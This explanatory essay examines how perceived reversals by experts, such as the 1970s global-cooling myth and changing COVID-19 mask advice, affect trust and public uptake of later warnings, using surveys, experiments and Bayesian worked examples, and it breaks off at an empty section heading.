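# How perceived reversals by experts affect whether the public heeds later warnings about technology, including AI

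## What a perceived reversal is and how it could affect later warnings

Most people cannot check whether a virus spreads through the air, whether a reactor is safe or whether a new technology could get out of hand. They rely on experts such as scientists, health agencies, weather services and regulators. Experts sometimes change what they say, often because they have learned something new. Researchers have studied whether people who see experts change their minds heed their later warnings about pandemics, diet, storms, radiation and food safety. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because scientists are warning of AI dangers that mostly lie in the future, and the public may judge those warnings partly by how earlier ones turned out.

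A perceived reversal occurs when the public believes that experts now say the opposite of what they said before, whether or not they do. An agency can lose a good deal of trust if people wrongly think it changed its advice, and it may lose none if it makes a change that nobody notices.

### Four kinds of reversal

A changed instruction occurs when experts advise one action and later the opposite. Early in 2020, for example, several health authorities told the public not to wear masks, and within months they told people to wear them. A withdrawn reassurance occurs when experts say that something is safe and later that it is dangerous. Japanese authorities, for instance, had said the country's nuclear plants were safe before they evacuated the towns around Fukushima in 2011. A false alarm is a warning of harm that does not occur, such as a tornado warning when no tornado comes.

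A revised forecast is a published prediction whose authors later change its date, size or probability. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) describes an example. In 1971 the climate scientists Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that a fourfold rise in fine particles in the air could be enough to trigger an ice age. Critics found flaws, Rasool and Schneider conceded some, and by 1975 Schneider had helped to show that the 1971 paper overestimated the cooling.

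These cases differ in what contradicts the experts. Experts contradict their own earlier words when they change an instruction or withdraw a reassurance. In a false alarm, the predicted event doesn't happen, which contradicts the warning even if nobody retracts it. A revised forecast may not contradict the original warning. Moving a date by five years leaves the warning standing, though a headline can easily make it look like a retreat.

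Perceived reversals also differ in direction. If a warning proves unfounded, people have a reason to discount the next one, but if experts withdraw a reassurance, people have a reason to doubt later reassurances and might even be quicker to believe bad news. So a finding that "reversals reduce trust" doesn't by itself show how people will respond to later warnings, because that depends on whether the experts had overstated or understated the danger.

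### Reversals that never happened

Leiserowitz, Smith and Marlon (2010) surveyed 2,030 American adults about the climate for *Americans' Knowledge of Climate Change*. Thirty-five percent thought that most scientists in the 1970s were predicting an ice age. At least 19 percent said they did not know, so not all of the other 65 percent rejected the claim. If the 35 percent were right, climate scientists would have completely reversed their position within a generation, and some writers have claimed that they did. Peterson and colleagues quote one from 1991 who wanted readers to remember, before they accepted global warming, that "the opposite theory was once scientific verity".

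Global cooling was not the consensus among climate scientists in the 1970s. Peterson and colleagues searched the archives of the American Meteorological Society, the journal *Nature* and the journal library JSTOR for work from 1965 to 1979 that was relevant to the climate of the coming decades or century. They found 7 papers that pointed to cooling, 44 that pointed to warming and 20 that pointed to neither. By 1983 other scientists had cited the warming papers 2,043 times and the cooling papers 325 times. Sorting the papers took some judgment, because many made no forecast and only worked out the effect of one influence, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide. But even if all 20 neutral papers had pointed to cooling, the warming papers would still have outnumbered the cooling papers by 44 to 27.

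The myth had some basis in fact. Average temperatures had fallen since the 1940s, mainly in the Northern Hemisphere, and researchers who studied past ice ages did expect another one, some thousands of years off, if humans left the climate alone. Later writers dropped the qualifications. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 report in which the National Science Board said the present warm period should be drawing to an end. He left out the words that put the next glacial age some 20,000 years away, as well as the next sentence, in which the board said it was possible, or even likely, that human interference had already set the climate on a different path.

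Newspapers contributed more innocently. In 1975 the *New York Times* ran an article under a headline about possible major cooling ahead, and the same reporter later wrote another headlined "Warming trend seen in climate". Different scientists had reached different results, and the newspaper had reported each as news, but a reader who saw both articles could reasonably conclude that scientists had changed their minds within a year.

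Carpenter, Geryk and colleagues (2015), in *Conflicting health information*, call information conflicting when two statements cannot logically both be true. They classify conflicts by, among other things, the number of sources and whether the statements date from the same time. A source that contradicts its own earlier statement has changed its advice. For example, the committee that advises the US government on vaccines recommended one dose of measles vaccine in 1987 and two in 1989. Several sources can contradict each other without any of them changing its advice. But news reports often attribute findings to "scientists" or "experts", and a reader who does not remember the names may recall the disagreement as a single body changing its advice.

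Some perceived reversals involve no contradiction. One study may report that a drug prevents heart attacks and another that it does not reduce deaths from heart disease, and both can be right. Carpenter and colleagues also imagine a survey of 50,000 people that links coffee to less heart disease, followed by a randomised trial of 2,500 that finds no link. Specialists would give more weight to the trial. A lay reader, who does not know that researchers rank some kinds of study above others, may see two equally reliable studies that disagree.

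Open disagreement among experts can also reduce trust, which makes the effect of a reversal hard to isolate. *The Impact of Information Presentation and Cognitive Dissonance on Processing Systematic Review Summaries* cites a review of experiments on how audiences react to scientific uncertainty. The reviewers found that, of the forms of uncertainty studied, disagreement among experts most clearly harmed trust and belief, and they found no case in which it had a positive effect. Some of the distrust that people blame on experts "changing their minds" may therefore be a reaction to experts disagreeing with each other.

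### Trust in competence and trust in honesty

People who think experts have reversed themselves still have to decide why, and their answer can affect their trust in the experts' competence or honesty. Trust in competence is the belief that a source knows the subject well enough to be right, and a sincere mistake damages it. Trust in honesty is the belief that a source says what it thinks and is not steering the listener for its own ends. Officials put that trust at risk if they are less than truthful in order to manage the public's behaviour, even if their advice was sound.

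Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, tested whether people judge a source's expertise separately from its honesty. They built a questionnaire with separate scores for expertise, integrity and benevolence (the last two together roughly make up trust in honesty). Then they showed 137 people in Germany a blog post on neurology with six possible authors and asked them to rate each author on a seven-point scale. A third-semester medical student scored 3.80 for expertise and 4.62 for integrity. A neurologist who had withheld findings that contradicted his earlier results scored 4.75 for expertise and 2.40 for integrity. So the participants distinguished a source who knows little from one who hides findings.

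Suspected dishonesty seems to damage an expert's whole reputation, while ignorance mostly lowers perceived expertise. The neurologist who withheld findings scored 3.5 points lower on integrity and more than a point lower on expertise than one who had pledged to publish all his data. The student scored 2.6 points lower on expertise than an eminent professor, but less than half a point lower on integrity. Part of this is surely fair, since a researcher who hides awkward results is also doing bad research. The ratings cover only six invented authors and come from a young, well-educated group, so they are weak evidence for a general rule. Still, they suggest that a reversal harms experts more when it looks like deception than when it looks like error.

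Some evidence suggests that people don't cleanly separate trustworthiness from competence. When Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) piloted several questions about a source's credibility for *Conflictive Uncertainty*, the answers correlated so closely (above 0.75) that they doubted whether lay people make this distinction, and they used a single question instead. This result is probably compatible with that of Hendriks and her colleagues, who told participants something specific about each author, whereas Zhu and colleagues used bloggers about whom participants knew almost nothing. People may distinguish the two qualities when they have relevant information about the source.

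A reversal need not lower people's opinion of the experts. Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, asked 605 Americans to rate possible causes of scientific disputes. The answers fell into three groups: the scientists' methods and competence, their interests and values, and the complexity of the subject. Someone who blames complexity can see experts disagree or change course without thinking less of them. But in earlier work by the same researchers, people who already distrusted scientists rated every explanation as more likely. Low trust can therefore affect how people interpret a reversal, as well as result from one.

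### From noticing a reversal to ignoring a warning

A reversal weakens the response to a later warning only if people notice the reversal, then trust the source less, then disbelieve its next warning, and then neither intend to act on it nor do so. Uptake means believing a warning, intending to act on it, acting on it, or supporting a policy because of it. Support for a policy matters most where individuals can do little to protect themselves.

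A perceived reversal need not lead people to ignore later warnings. They may attribute the change to new evidence and keep their trust. They may also distrust an agency but still believe its warning because a neighbour or a doctor repeats it. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) describes seeking confirmation from others as a normal part of the response to almost any alert. Before acting on a warning, people also try to understand it and decide whether they believe it and whether it concerns them.

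Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, set out a similar sequence of stages for environmental hazards and disasters. Few people go through every stage in order, and an extremely credible source may get people to evacuate at once without explaining why. Lindell and Perry write that a source with neither that credibility nor the power to compel people has to take them through the stages, and that if it skips some, people are likely to spend longer looking for information before they prepare. Lost trust may therefore lead people to delay rather than refuse. Delay does little harm when a danger is years away, but it does a great deal when a flood is an hour away.

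There is direct experimental evidence for the middle of the chain. In their first experiment, Zhu and colleagues asked 100 British and American adults to imagine choices about a medicine, a gamble, a share and a pair of headphones, with advice from two bloggers. Some participants read that both bloggers put the chance of a good outcome between 30 and 70 percent. Others read that one blogger said 30 percent and the other said 70. Although the range was the same, participants found the disagreeing bloggers less credible and had weaker preferences for the options. In a third experiment, the researchers offset the loss of credibility, and the effect on preferences shrank. Conflicting statements therefore seem to affect decisions partly by reducing trust. However, the bloggers contradicted each other rather than themselves, and the choices were hypothetical.

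Most studies of reversals likewise measure only the early links: whether people have noticed contradictory advice, how far they trust the source and perhaps what they intend to do. This is a serious limitation because intentions are a poor guide to action. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, report an estimate that 46 percent of people who intended to exercise did not. Some people also act without having intended to. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine in Hong Kong* cites a review of 47 experiments in which medium-to-large changes in intention produced only small-to-medium changes in behaviour. If the same holds for intentions that a reversal has weakened, a survey that finds a sharp drop in willingness to follow advice will overstate the change in behaviour.

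### Three kinds of evidence

A survey correlation shows that two things go together in a population. The British study *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash among consumers in the UK*, for example, surveyed 676 people once about contradictory advice, confusion and attitudes. Such a survey can cover a whole country and the advice people have actually encountered, but it cannot show which came first. Contradictions may cause distrust, distrustful people may be quicker to notice and remember contradictions, or a third factor, such as politics or choice of newspaper, may cause both.

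A randomised survey experiment deals with this problem by assigning participants at random to read different versions of a text. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief in scientific disagreements*, the researchers varied who disagreed with a scientist's claim. Participants believed the claim slightly less when the dissenter was an expert in the same field than when the dissenter was an expert in another field (6.37 against 6.83), while a vested interest on its own made no clear difference to belief. Random assignment allows the researchers to attribute the gap to the dissenter's expertise. It does not show whether the effect lasts beyond the questionnaire, or whether reading a paragraph about an invented expert has the same effect as following months of news about a real one.

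In a natural experiment, events outside the researchers' control expose some people to a reversal but not others who are otherwise similar. Suppose one country's health agency withdraws a recommendation that a neighboring country's agency keeps. Researchers can then compare the two countries, and they can often count actions, such as vaccinations, sales or evacuations, instead of relying on survey answers. This makes natural experiments the best hope for testing the last link in the chain. However, the reversal is not assigned at random. The agency may have changed its advice because the danger had changed, in which case people there would have behaved differently even if their trust in the agency had stayed the same.

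## How a listener should update trust after a reversal

Surveys and experiments can measure how much trust people lose after a reversal, but judging whether they lose too much requires knowing how much a sensible listener would lose. This can be calculated with Bayes' rule, a theorem for updating beliefs on new evidence. For each possible explanation of the evidence, the listener multiplies how likely the explanation seemed beforehand by how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true. Dividing each result by the sum of all the results gives the new belief in that explanation. A reversal should therefore reduce trust in an expert's competence only if incompetent experts reverse themselves more often than competent ones do, and the loss should depend on how much more often.

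### A worked example

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 70 percent chance that an expert is competent and gives correct verdicts 90 percent of the time, and a 30 percent chance that the expert is guessing and is right half the time. The expert then gives two conflicting verdicts, each from independent evidence, on a fact that does not change, such as whether a certain chemical causes cancer.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 0.70 probability that an expert is competent, meaning right 90% of the time, and a 0.30 probability that the expert is guessing. If the expert gives conflicting verdicts on a yes-or-no question, one is right and the other is wrong. The probability of such a conflict is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for a competent expert and 0.50 for a guesser. Multiplying by the listener's starting beliefs gives 0.70 × 0.18 = 0.126 for competence and 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.150 for guessing.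 Trust in the expert's competence therefore falls from 0.70 to 0.126 / 0.276, or about 0.46. If the verdicts had agreed, it would have risen to about 0.79.

A fair-minded listener can therefore lose much of their trust after one reversal. But this calculation assumes that the expert had equally good evidence both times, which is often false early in an epidemic or soon after an accident. Suppose the listener knows that competent experts reverse themselves 40 percent of the time when the early evidence is thin. (They would do so if their first verdicts were right 62.5 percent of the time and their later ones 90 percent.) The probability that the expert is competent and reverses is then 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28, compared with the same 0.15 for a guesser, so trust falls only to about 0.65. If the early evidence were no better than a coin toss, competent experts would reverse as often as guessers,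 and a reversal should not change the listener's trust.

The quality of the early evidence also affects what the listener should now believe about the chemical. Two conflicting verdicts based on equally good evidence cancel out, so a listener who started undecided is undecided again. If the first verdict was based on thin evidence, the listener should lean towards the second, which in this example has a probability of about 0.72 of being right. Someone who ignores both versions of a changed instruction is treating them as equally well founded.

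A listener who expects experts never to be wrong will react far more harshly to a reversal. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares several Bayesian models of a listener who is unsure how reliable a source is. In one, which the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed, a reliable source is never wrong and an unreliable one answers at random. On those assumptions, a reliable source can't contradict itself about a fixed fact, so a single reversal would reduce trust to zero. Bovens and Hartmann meant this as a simplification, but some people may really believe that true experts don't make mistakes. Two people can therefore reason correctly about the same reversal and still differ widely in how much they trust the expert afterwards, because they started with different beliefs about how often good experts are wrong.

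### From lower trust to a different decision

Now suppose the same expert warns of a harm the listener had thought 10 percent likely. If warnings are as accurate as the earlier verdicts, a competent expert warns 90 percent of the time when the harm is coming and 10 percent of the time when it is not, while a guesser warns half the time in either case. At a trust of 0.70, the listener should expect the expert to be right 78 percent of the time (0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.5), and the warning raises the probability of harm to about 28 percent. At a trust of 0.46, the expected accuracy is 68 percent, and the warning raises the probability of harm to only about 19 percent. If the listener had allowed for thin early evidence, the warning would raise it to about 26 percent.

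*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives a more general version of this calculation. A partly trusting person treats a source as a mixture of what it is supposed to be and a less flattering alternative, weighted by the person's degree of trust.

The warning itself also changes trust. As Merdes and colleagues explain, a Bayesian listener who is unsure about a source revises two beliefs at once, one about the claim and one about the source. A competent expert would issue the warning with a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, the same as the probability of a reversal in the first calculation. So if an expert who has never reversed a position warns of something the listener gives a 10 percent chance, the listener's trust in that expert also drops from 0.70 to 0.46, at least until events show whether the warning was right. People seem to react in roughly this way. In the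 experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, participants rated sources as more reliable when they made claims the participants expected.

Whether a lower probability of harm leads to a different action depends on what is at stake. If a precaution costs C and averts a loss of L, and the probability of harm is p, then doing nothing costs p × L on average. Under the cost-loss rule, a person who wants to keep average costs down should take the precaution when p is greater than C/L.

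Suppose flood barriers would cost a household $230 and prevent $1,000 of damage. The household should buy them if the chance of a flood is above 23 percent. The expert's earlier reversal lowers the household's estimate of that chance from 28 percent to 19 percent, so it changes the decision. If the barriers cost $100, the household should buy them with or without the reversal, and if they cost $500, it should not buy them in either case. The lost trust matters only when the barriers cost between about 19 and 28 percent of the damage they would prevent.

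A large fall in trust may therefore change few decisions. The effect on a population depends on how many people have a ratio inside that band. When a precaution costs very little compared with the harm, a warning from a half-trusted source should be enough to justify it. However, the band moves with the listener's starting belief. If the harm has a prior probability of 1 percent, the same warning raises it to about 3.5 percent at the old level of trust and 2.1 percent at the new one, so only people whose precautions cost even less relative to the loss have reason to act.

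The rule is also limited because it assumes that the precaution works completely and that people can put a value on the loss. It treats the warning as fixed, even though forecasters who know that false alarms reduce trust in them have to decide how readily to warn.

### When the listener also doubts the expert's honesty

The worked example assumes that the expert may be ignorant but is always honest. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* replaces the single trait of reliability with two, bias and expertise, because a listener may need to infer both from what a source says. When the listener doubts an expert's honesty, a reversal can be evidence in the expert's favour, because someone pushing a product or a policy has little reason to change position when the evidence changes.

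Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, modelled this problem and tested the model in an experiment. An advisor and a guesser play several rounds of a game about a pot that is equally likely to be blue or red and never changes colour. In each round the advisor receives weak evidence about the colour and tells the guesser "blue" or "red", and the guesser then guesses. An unbiased advisor profits when the guess is right. A blue-biased advisor profits whenever the guesser chooses blue, and a red-biased advisor whenever the guesser chooses red. The guesser knows how common each type of advisor is but not which type this one is.

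Because the colour is fixed in this game, an advisor who changes their answer contradicts their earlier advice. In most earlier models of advisors with uncertain motives, the fact in question changed from round to round, so a new answer didn't contradict the previous one.

In theory, a biased advisor always names the favoured colour, so an advisor who switches must be unbiased. But the switch is only weak evidence for the new colour, because the advisor's running count has only just tipped towards it. In the experiment the advisor drew three balls a round, so right after a switch to blue, blue could lead by three balls at most. A guesser who had privately drawn four more red balls than blue should then stay with red.

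Repetition is also ambiguous, because an unbiased advisor with strong evidence and a biased advisor with no evidence will both repeat the same colour. Kamijo and colleagues work out an extreme case in which the advisor gives the same hint in all ten rounds, and the guesser draws one ball each round that contradicts it. The guesser should then reject the hint, even after starting out 96 percent sure that the advisor was unbiased.

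In the model, however, a guesser with no evidence of their own follows every hint, no matter how likely bias is or whether the advisor has switched. The advisor might be honest, so any hint is better than none. In the second round, a switched hint can even be more reliable than a repeated one. Suppose half of all advisors are biased, and unbiased ones follow their evidence and keep to their earlier hint if the count is tied. With the experiment's odds, a switched hint is then right about 69 percent of the time and a repeated one about 59 percent, because many of the repeated hints come from biased advisors.

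### What people did with flipped and repeated advice

Kamijo and colleagues recruited 262 people from a student pool at Waseda University in Japan. The blue pot held three blue balls and two red ones, and the red pot held three red and two blue. Each round, the advisor drew three balls, returning each to the pot, and sent the guesser a hint. Correct guesses raised the guesser's chance of winning 500 yen. The researchers set the chance that the advisor was unbiased at 50, 80 or 100 percent, and varied whether the advisor was a person or a computer. In some of the games with human advisors, the guesser also drew one ball each round.

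When the advisor was a person who might be biased, guessers without their own evidence followed only about 75 percent of hints, although theory predicts they would follow all of them. They were less likely to follow a hint that differed from the previous one, and less likely to follow a hint the more often the advisor had repeated it. If the estimates are read as changes in odds, the usual scale for such a model, a changed hint cut the odds of following by more than half, and each further repetition cut them by about a fifth. Someone who would otherwise follow a hint 75 percent of the time would follow a changed hint about 56 percent of the time.

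The guessers may have had better reason to distrust flips than the theory implies. In 89.5 percent of their decisions, unbiased human advisors named the majority colour among the three balls they had just drawn, instead of keeping a careful running count. Each hint from such an advisor is right about 65 percent of the time and deserves equal weight, so after three "red" hints and one "blue", the pot is still probably red and a guesser is right to ignore the flip. The guessers had no similar reason to distrust repetition. As Kamijo and colleagues point out, a run of identical hints from such an advisor is good evidence for that colour, and a guesser should still follow it.

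When guessers knew that a human advisor was unbiased, repetition no longer put them off, but a reversal still did, about as strongly as before. This supports the view that people dislike repetition because they suspect bias, and dislike reversals because they doubt the advisor's knowledge.

Participants trusted computers more than people, but not unconditionally. When a computer was certain to be unbiased, they showed no significant resistance to its flips or repetition. When it might be biased, its flips still carried a statistically significant penalty, nearly as large as the one for a human's. Kamijo and colleagues' summary, that resistance to both effectively disappears with a computer advisor, doesn't fully reflect this. The extra trust was also sometimes undeserved. Among guessers with a biased advisor, those advised by a computer followed its hints about 15 percentage points more often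 than those advised by a person.

After the game, guessers who had faced possible bias estimated the chance that their advisor was unbiased. Their estimates, relative to the starting odds, were about 1.5 percentage points higher for each additional flip. So the same people who were reluctant to follow a flipped hint took flips as a sign of honesty, and a survey that asked only whether they "trusted" the advisor could have missed both reactions. In practice, flips were a weaker sign of honesty than the theory implies. Biased human advisors had no reason to flip, yet they averaged 2.88 flips in ten rounds, compared with 3.66 for unbiased ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

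Guessers who drew their own balls relied heavily on them. They were much more likely to follow a hint that agreed with the balls they had seen, and in these games flips no longer had a clear effect. Kamijo and colleagues found no sign that these guessers did worse, though the researchers had feared that private evidence would lead people to reject good advice. The guessers were also better at rejecting wrong hints. The public often has its own evidence about a storm or a contagious disease, but it has much less about a danger that nobody has yet experienced, and there it depends more on what it thinks of the experts.

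These results need replication. Each condition had only about 20 guessers, the researchers did not preregister the study, and a coloured pot arouses none of the fear or political loyalty that a pandemic does. Games with possibly biased human advisors lasted 10 rounds, while those with computers or with humans known to be unbiased lasted 20, so game length may explain part of the differences. An appendix table gives identical estimates for two separate computer conditions, which looks like a copying error.

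### Why experts may refuse to change their minds

In the older economic models of reputation, listeners doubt only the expert's ability, and the expert knows it. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, consider a manager who makes investment decisions on a project over time and wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager exaggerates new information. Later the manager becomes unwilling to act on it, because changing course means admitting that an earlier choice was wrong.

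The temptation to stand firm is easiest to see by asking what the listener in the worked example will think once the truth comes out. Starting from a trust of 0.70, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| The expert's two verdicts | Trust afterwards, if both had good evidence | Trust afterwards, if the first had thin evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Wrong, then right | 0.46 | 0.76 |
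| Right, then wrong | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Wrong both times | 0.09 | 0.26 |

An expert who gets new evidence against an earlier verdict can revise it and end in one of the middle rows, or repeat it and risk the bottom row for a chance at the top one. Revising is much safer when the early evidence was thin. An expert who changes to the right answer ends up more trusted than at the start.

Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, analyses this gamble for experts who differ in ability and report twice to an employer. If everyone's first reports are unreliable enough, all experts report honestly, and a change of mind is not a bad sign. If able experts are often right the first time, less able ones start to defend their first reports. In one of Li's examples, only one expert in a thousand is able, and able experts' first reports would be right 95 percent of the time. The other experts'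 first evidence is worthless, but their second evidence is right 90 percent of the time. When the second evidence contradicts their first report, they still repeat that report half the time.

Li argues, contrary to the earlier models, that a reversal can be a sign of ability. More able experts have more confidence in new evidence and follow it. When an employer pays far more for highly accurate advice than for fairly accurate advice, enough less able experts keep their original position that an expert who changes position is more likely to be able than one who does not. Li suggests that this may apply to decisions with catastrophic consequences, such as wars or preparations for natural disasters, while people may value consistency more in routine forecasting. The prediction depends on the audience understanding the experts' incentives, and the general public may not understand them.

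Falk and Zimmermann found that people reward consistency. For *Preferences for Consistency* (2011), they asked students in Bonn to estimate how often the letter "e" appeared in two texts that, as the students knew, contained the same number. Other participants then saw only how far apart each person's two estimates were, and chose one of two people to make a further estimate on their behalf. Seventy-five percent chose the more consistent person. That would have been a sensible choice in a control group that nobody was judging, where more consistent estimators were also more accurate. But students who knew they would be judged made their two estimates agree more closely, with an average difference of 17 compared with 54 in the control group, and their consistency no longer indicated their accuracy. A public that punishes every reversal could likewise push experts to stay consistent, so that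 their consistency would no longer indicate whether they are right.

In the model in Lukyanov's *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025), a forecaster who learns that a colleague agrees with her first forecast may disregard new evidence against it. When missing a danger and acting on a false alarm are equally harmful, the best policy under certain conditions is to tell forecasters about some agreements and no disagreements until they have revised. A forecaster who hears nothing then has some reason to suspect disagreement, which makes it easier for her to revise. The gain over telling forecasters everything is small, about three more correct decisions per thousand in one illustration. When missing a danger is nine times as harmful as acting on a false alarm, telling them nothing can work better than this selective policy.

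Experts could avoid some of these problems by saying how weak their early evidence is, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) show in *Professional Advice* why that may be hard. In their model, an expert who wants to appear well informed can credibly convey which way the evidence points but not how strongly. One way experts try to address this problem is by forewarning listeners that the advice is likely to change.

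Experts may also protect their reputations by keeping quiet. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports an experiment in which an advisor recommended for or against a joint investment to five investors, who needed one another's participation to profit. Advisors often withheld a recommendation to invest even when investing could have benefited everyone, and investors were more likely to follow advisors who recommended it sparingly. Each advisor then moved to a new group of investors, who could see the advisor's record. The new investors were less likely to follow advisors who had given the previous group more bad advice, although that advice had cost the new investors nothing. Of the remedies tested, giving advisors more accurate information helped most.

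## Changed pandemic guidance and trust in health authorities

The advice on face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic is probably the best-known recent change in official guidance. People who heard it had much more at stake than players in a laboratory game. They faced a new disease, and many had strong political loyalties.

### What the authorities said about masks

Until April 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US federal public health agency, discouraged people without symptoms from wearing masks. According to *COVID Timeline*, a chronology of the pandemic's first year, this was mainly to save scarce surgical masks and N95 respirators for health workers. On 3 April the CDC urged everyone to wear a mask in public, because evidence was growing that infected people without symptoms could pass on the virus. People could sew cloth masks at home instead of competing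 with hospitals for supplies.

On 6 April 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) still wanted to reserve medical masks for health workers. In *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19*, it said it saw no evidence that masks protected healthy people in the wider community from infection. It also warned that masks might give people a false sense of security, lead them to touch their faces, cost them money and take supplies from those who needed them most. On 5 June, WHO updated the advice with new information on transmission by people without symptoms. It now advised governments to encourage the public to wear masks where the virus was spreading and people could not keep their distance.

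In 2021 the US advice changed several more times. On 30 January the CDC ordered travellers on planes, buses and subways to wear masks, and refusing became a violation of federal law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A timeline of the CDC’s advice on face masks* (2021). On 8 March the CDC said that fully vaccinated people could meet indoors in small groups without masks. In May it said they could go without masks in most indoor public places. In July, as the more contagious Delta variant spread, it asked them to wear masks again in areas with high transmission.

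In 2020, the early and later advice on masks could not both be right, because whether masks slow the spread of the virus was a fixed fact, like the colour of the pot in Kamijo and colleagues' game. In 2021, the facts changed when most adults could get a vaccine and again when a new variant arrived, so good advice would have changed even if nobody had made a mistake. But someone who remembers only that the CDC said "masks off" and then "masks on" may count every change as a reversal.

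### Why the shortage raised doubts about honesty

Officials said that healthy people did not need masks and that nurses needed them badly. Both statements can be true, since nurses spend hours close to infected patients and learn to fit their masks properly. But the shortage of masks gave officials a motive to play down their benefits, whether or not they did. When officials later recommended masks, a listener could question either their competence or their honesty. They might have lacked evidence in March, or they might have suspected all along that masks worked and kept quiet to stop people from buying them.

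*COVID-19 and Masking Disparities* analysed comments on the CDC's Facebook page from before and after the agency changed its mask guidance. In 74 posts, or 7 percent, people were furious that the CDC had apparently contradicted itself. One user wrote that when the government called masks unnecessary, "red flags went up for me and I started wearing one in public". This person's distrust led to more caution, and the reversal then seemed to prove the distrust right. In three times as many posts (224), people said that cloth masks would help protect others, which was the CDC's new position. People who comment on an agency's Facebook page are not a fair sample of the public, so these counts are weak evidence of how common each reaction was.

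### Reminding people that the advice had changed

In October 2020, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues tested whether reminders of changed advice make people think less of experts (*A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, 2021). They recruited 190 people in Canada and 110 in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read four short passages, on masks, distancing, transmission by people without symptoms and transmission by children. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read passages that stressed either consistency or change. In the consistent version of the mask passage, officials had advised people "months ago" to wear masks and still did. In the inconsistent version, officials had advised against masks "months ago" and now recommended them. Both versions were true in October 2020,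 because "months ago" could refer to a time before or after the advice changed.

Participants then rated scientists and public health authorities on seven-point scales. Those who had read the inconsistent version rated scientists 0.44 points lower for expertise and 0.36 points lower for trustworthiness. They rated health authorities 0.47 and 0.31 points lower, respectively, although the difference in trustworthiness was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). So the reminders seem to have reduced trust in competence and honesty by similar amounts.

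These effects are small compared with the 3.5-point gap in integrity that Hendriks and her colleagues found for the neurologist who hid findings. However, everyone in the Canadian and American sample had already lived through the changes in advice. The inconsistent passages added only 0.43 points to their ratings of how much the recommendations had changed. The experiment therefore measured the effect of reminding people of the reversals, which may have done more damage before it began.

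The effects on intentions were mixed. Participants who read about changes were about as willing to be vaccinated as the others (the difference of 0.12 on a five-point scale could easily be chance). Gretton and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, because more than 80 percent of participants already said they would probably or definitely get the vaccine. The cost-loss rule also predicts little change when few people are close to undecided.

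The researchers also asked participants how willing they were to download a contact-tracing app, which warns users who have been near an infected person. Among Canadians, average willingness was 3.16 out of 5 after the consistent passages and 2.41 after the inconsistent ones. Among Americans, it was nearly the same, at 2.32 and 2.39. Nationality may not explain why the results differed, because the two groups were asked about different apps and the researchers at first used stricter recruitment criteria in Canada. The comparison was also exploratory and covered only 222 people.

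In all four inconsistent passages, the experts had first understated the danger. They had advised against masks and later recommended them. They had also suggested that people without symptoms might not spread the virus, that children might spread it less than adults and that two metres was a safe distance, and newer evidence suggested otherwise each time. Participants trusted the experts less and were no more willing to take precautions, although they could have concluded that these experts tend to be too relaxed and that their next warning deserves extra attention. The experiment did not include reversals in the other direction, so it doesn't show whether exaggerating the danger would have reduced trust in the experts more.

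A second study by the same team found that forewarning removed the harm from the reminders.

### When a president changes his position

Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey, in *When guidance changes*, tested whether a government's earlier position affects belief in its later statements. In early April 2020, they showed about 1,900 Americans the CDC's latest projection of coronavirus deaths, after reminding a randomly chosen group of them that President Donald Trump had played down the threat. People who got the reminder revised their own estimates of the death toll less after seeing the projection and reported lower trust in the government. Participants' answers affected how much money they received, which gave them a reason to state their real beliefs.

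Trump had reversed himself, but the projection came from the CDC. A reminder about the president would have given participants little reason to doubt the agency's figures if they had distinguished between the two. They seem to have treated the government as a single source, just as newspaper readers may treat "scientists" as one. An agency can therefore lose credibility because of someone else's reversal.

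A scientist's reversal may not have the same effect. Voters expect a president to have political reasons for what he says, so they may treat a change in his position as evidence about his interests more than about the virus. Many also like or dislike him for reasons unrelated to the disease. Scientists have interests too, but the public has more reason to expect them to follow the evidence, and a change in their position could simply reflect new evidence.

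One group read Trump's dismissive remarks about the virus, while the comparison group read neutral statements, such as one saying that the virus had affected American life. Both groups then read statements in which he acknowledged the risk. Gretton and colleagues also point out that the dismissive remarks may have lowered trust because they conflicted with what he said later, or because participants already thought they were wrong. A better comparison would have included people who read the dismissive remarks without his later acknowledgment of the risk.

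It is also unclear whether the reminder made people underestimate the danger. If people responded less to the CDC's number, those who had expected fewer deaths would have stayed too optimistic, and those who had expected more would have stayed too pessimistic. A weaker response to an official number means officials have less influence, but it doesn't necessarily mean people are less cautious.

According to *A Failure to Communicate?*, the public learned in September 2020 that Trump had played down the virus in a March interview and had said he did so to avoid panic. Participants in April could not have known this. A similar experiment in October might have found a larger effect, because it would have reminded people of an admitted attempt to manage their feelings, which is more damaging than a change of mind.

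### Projections that change

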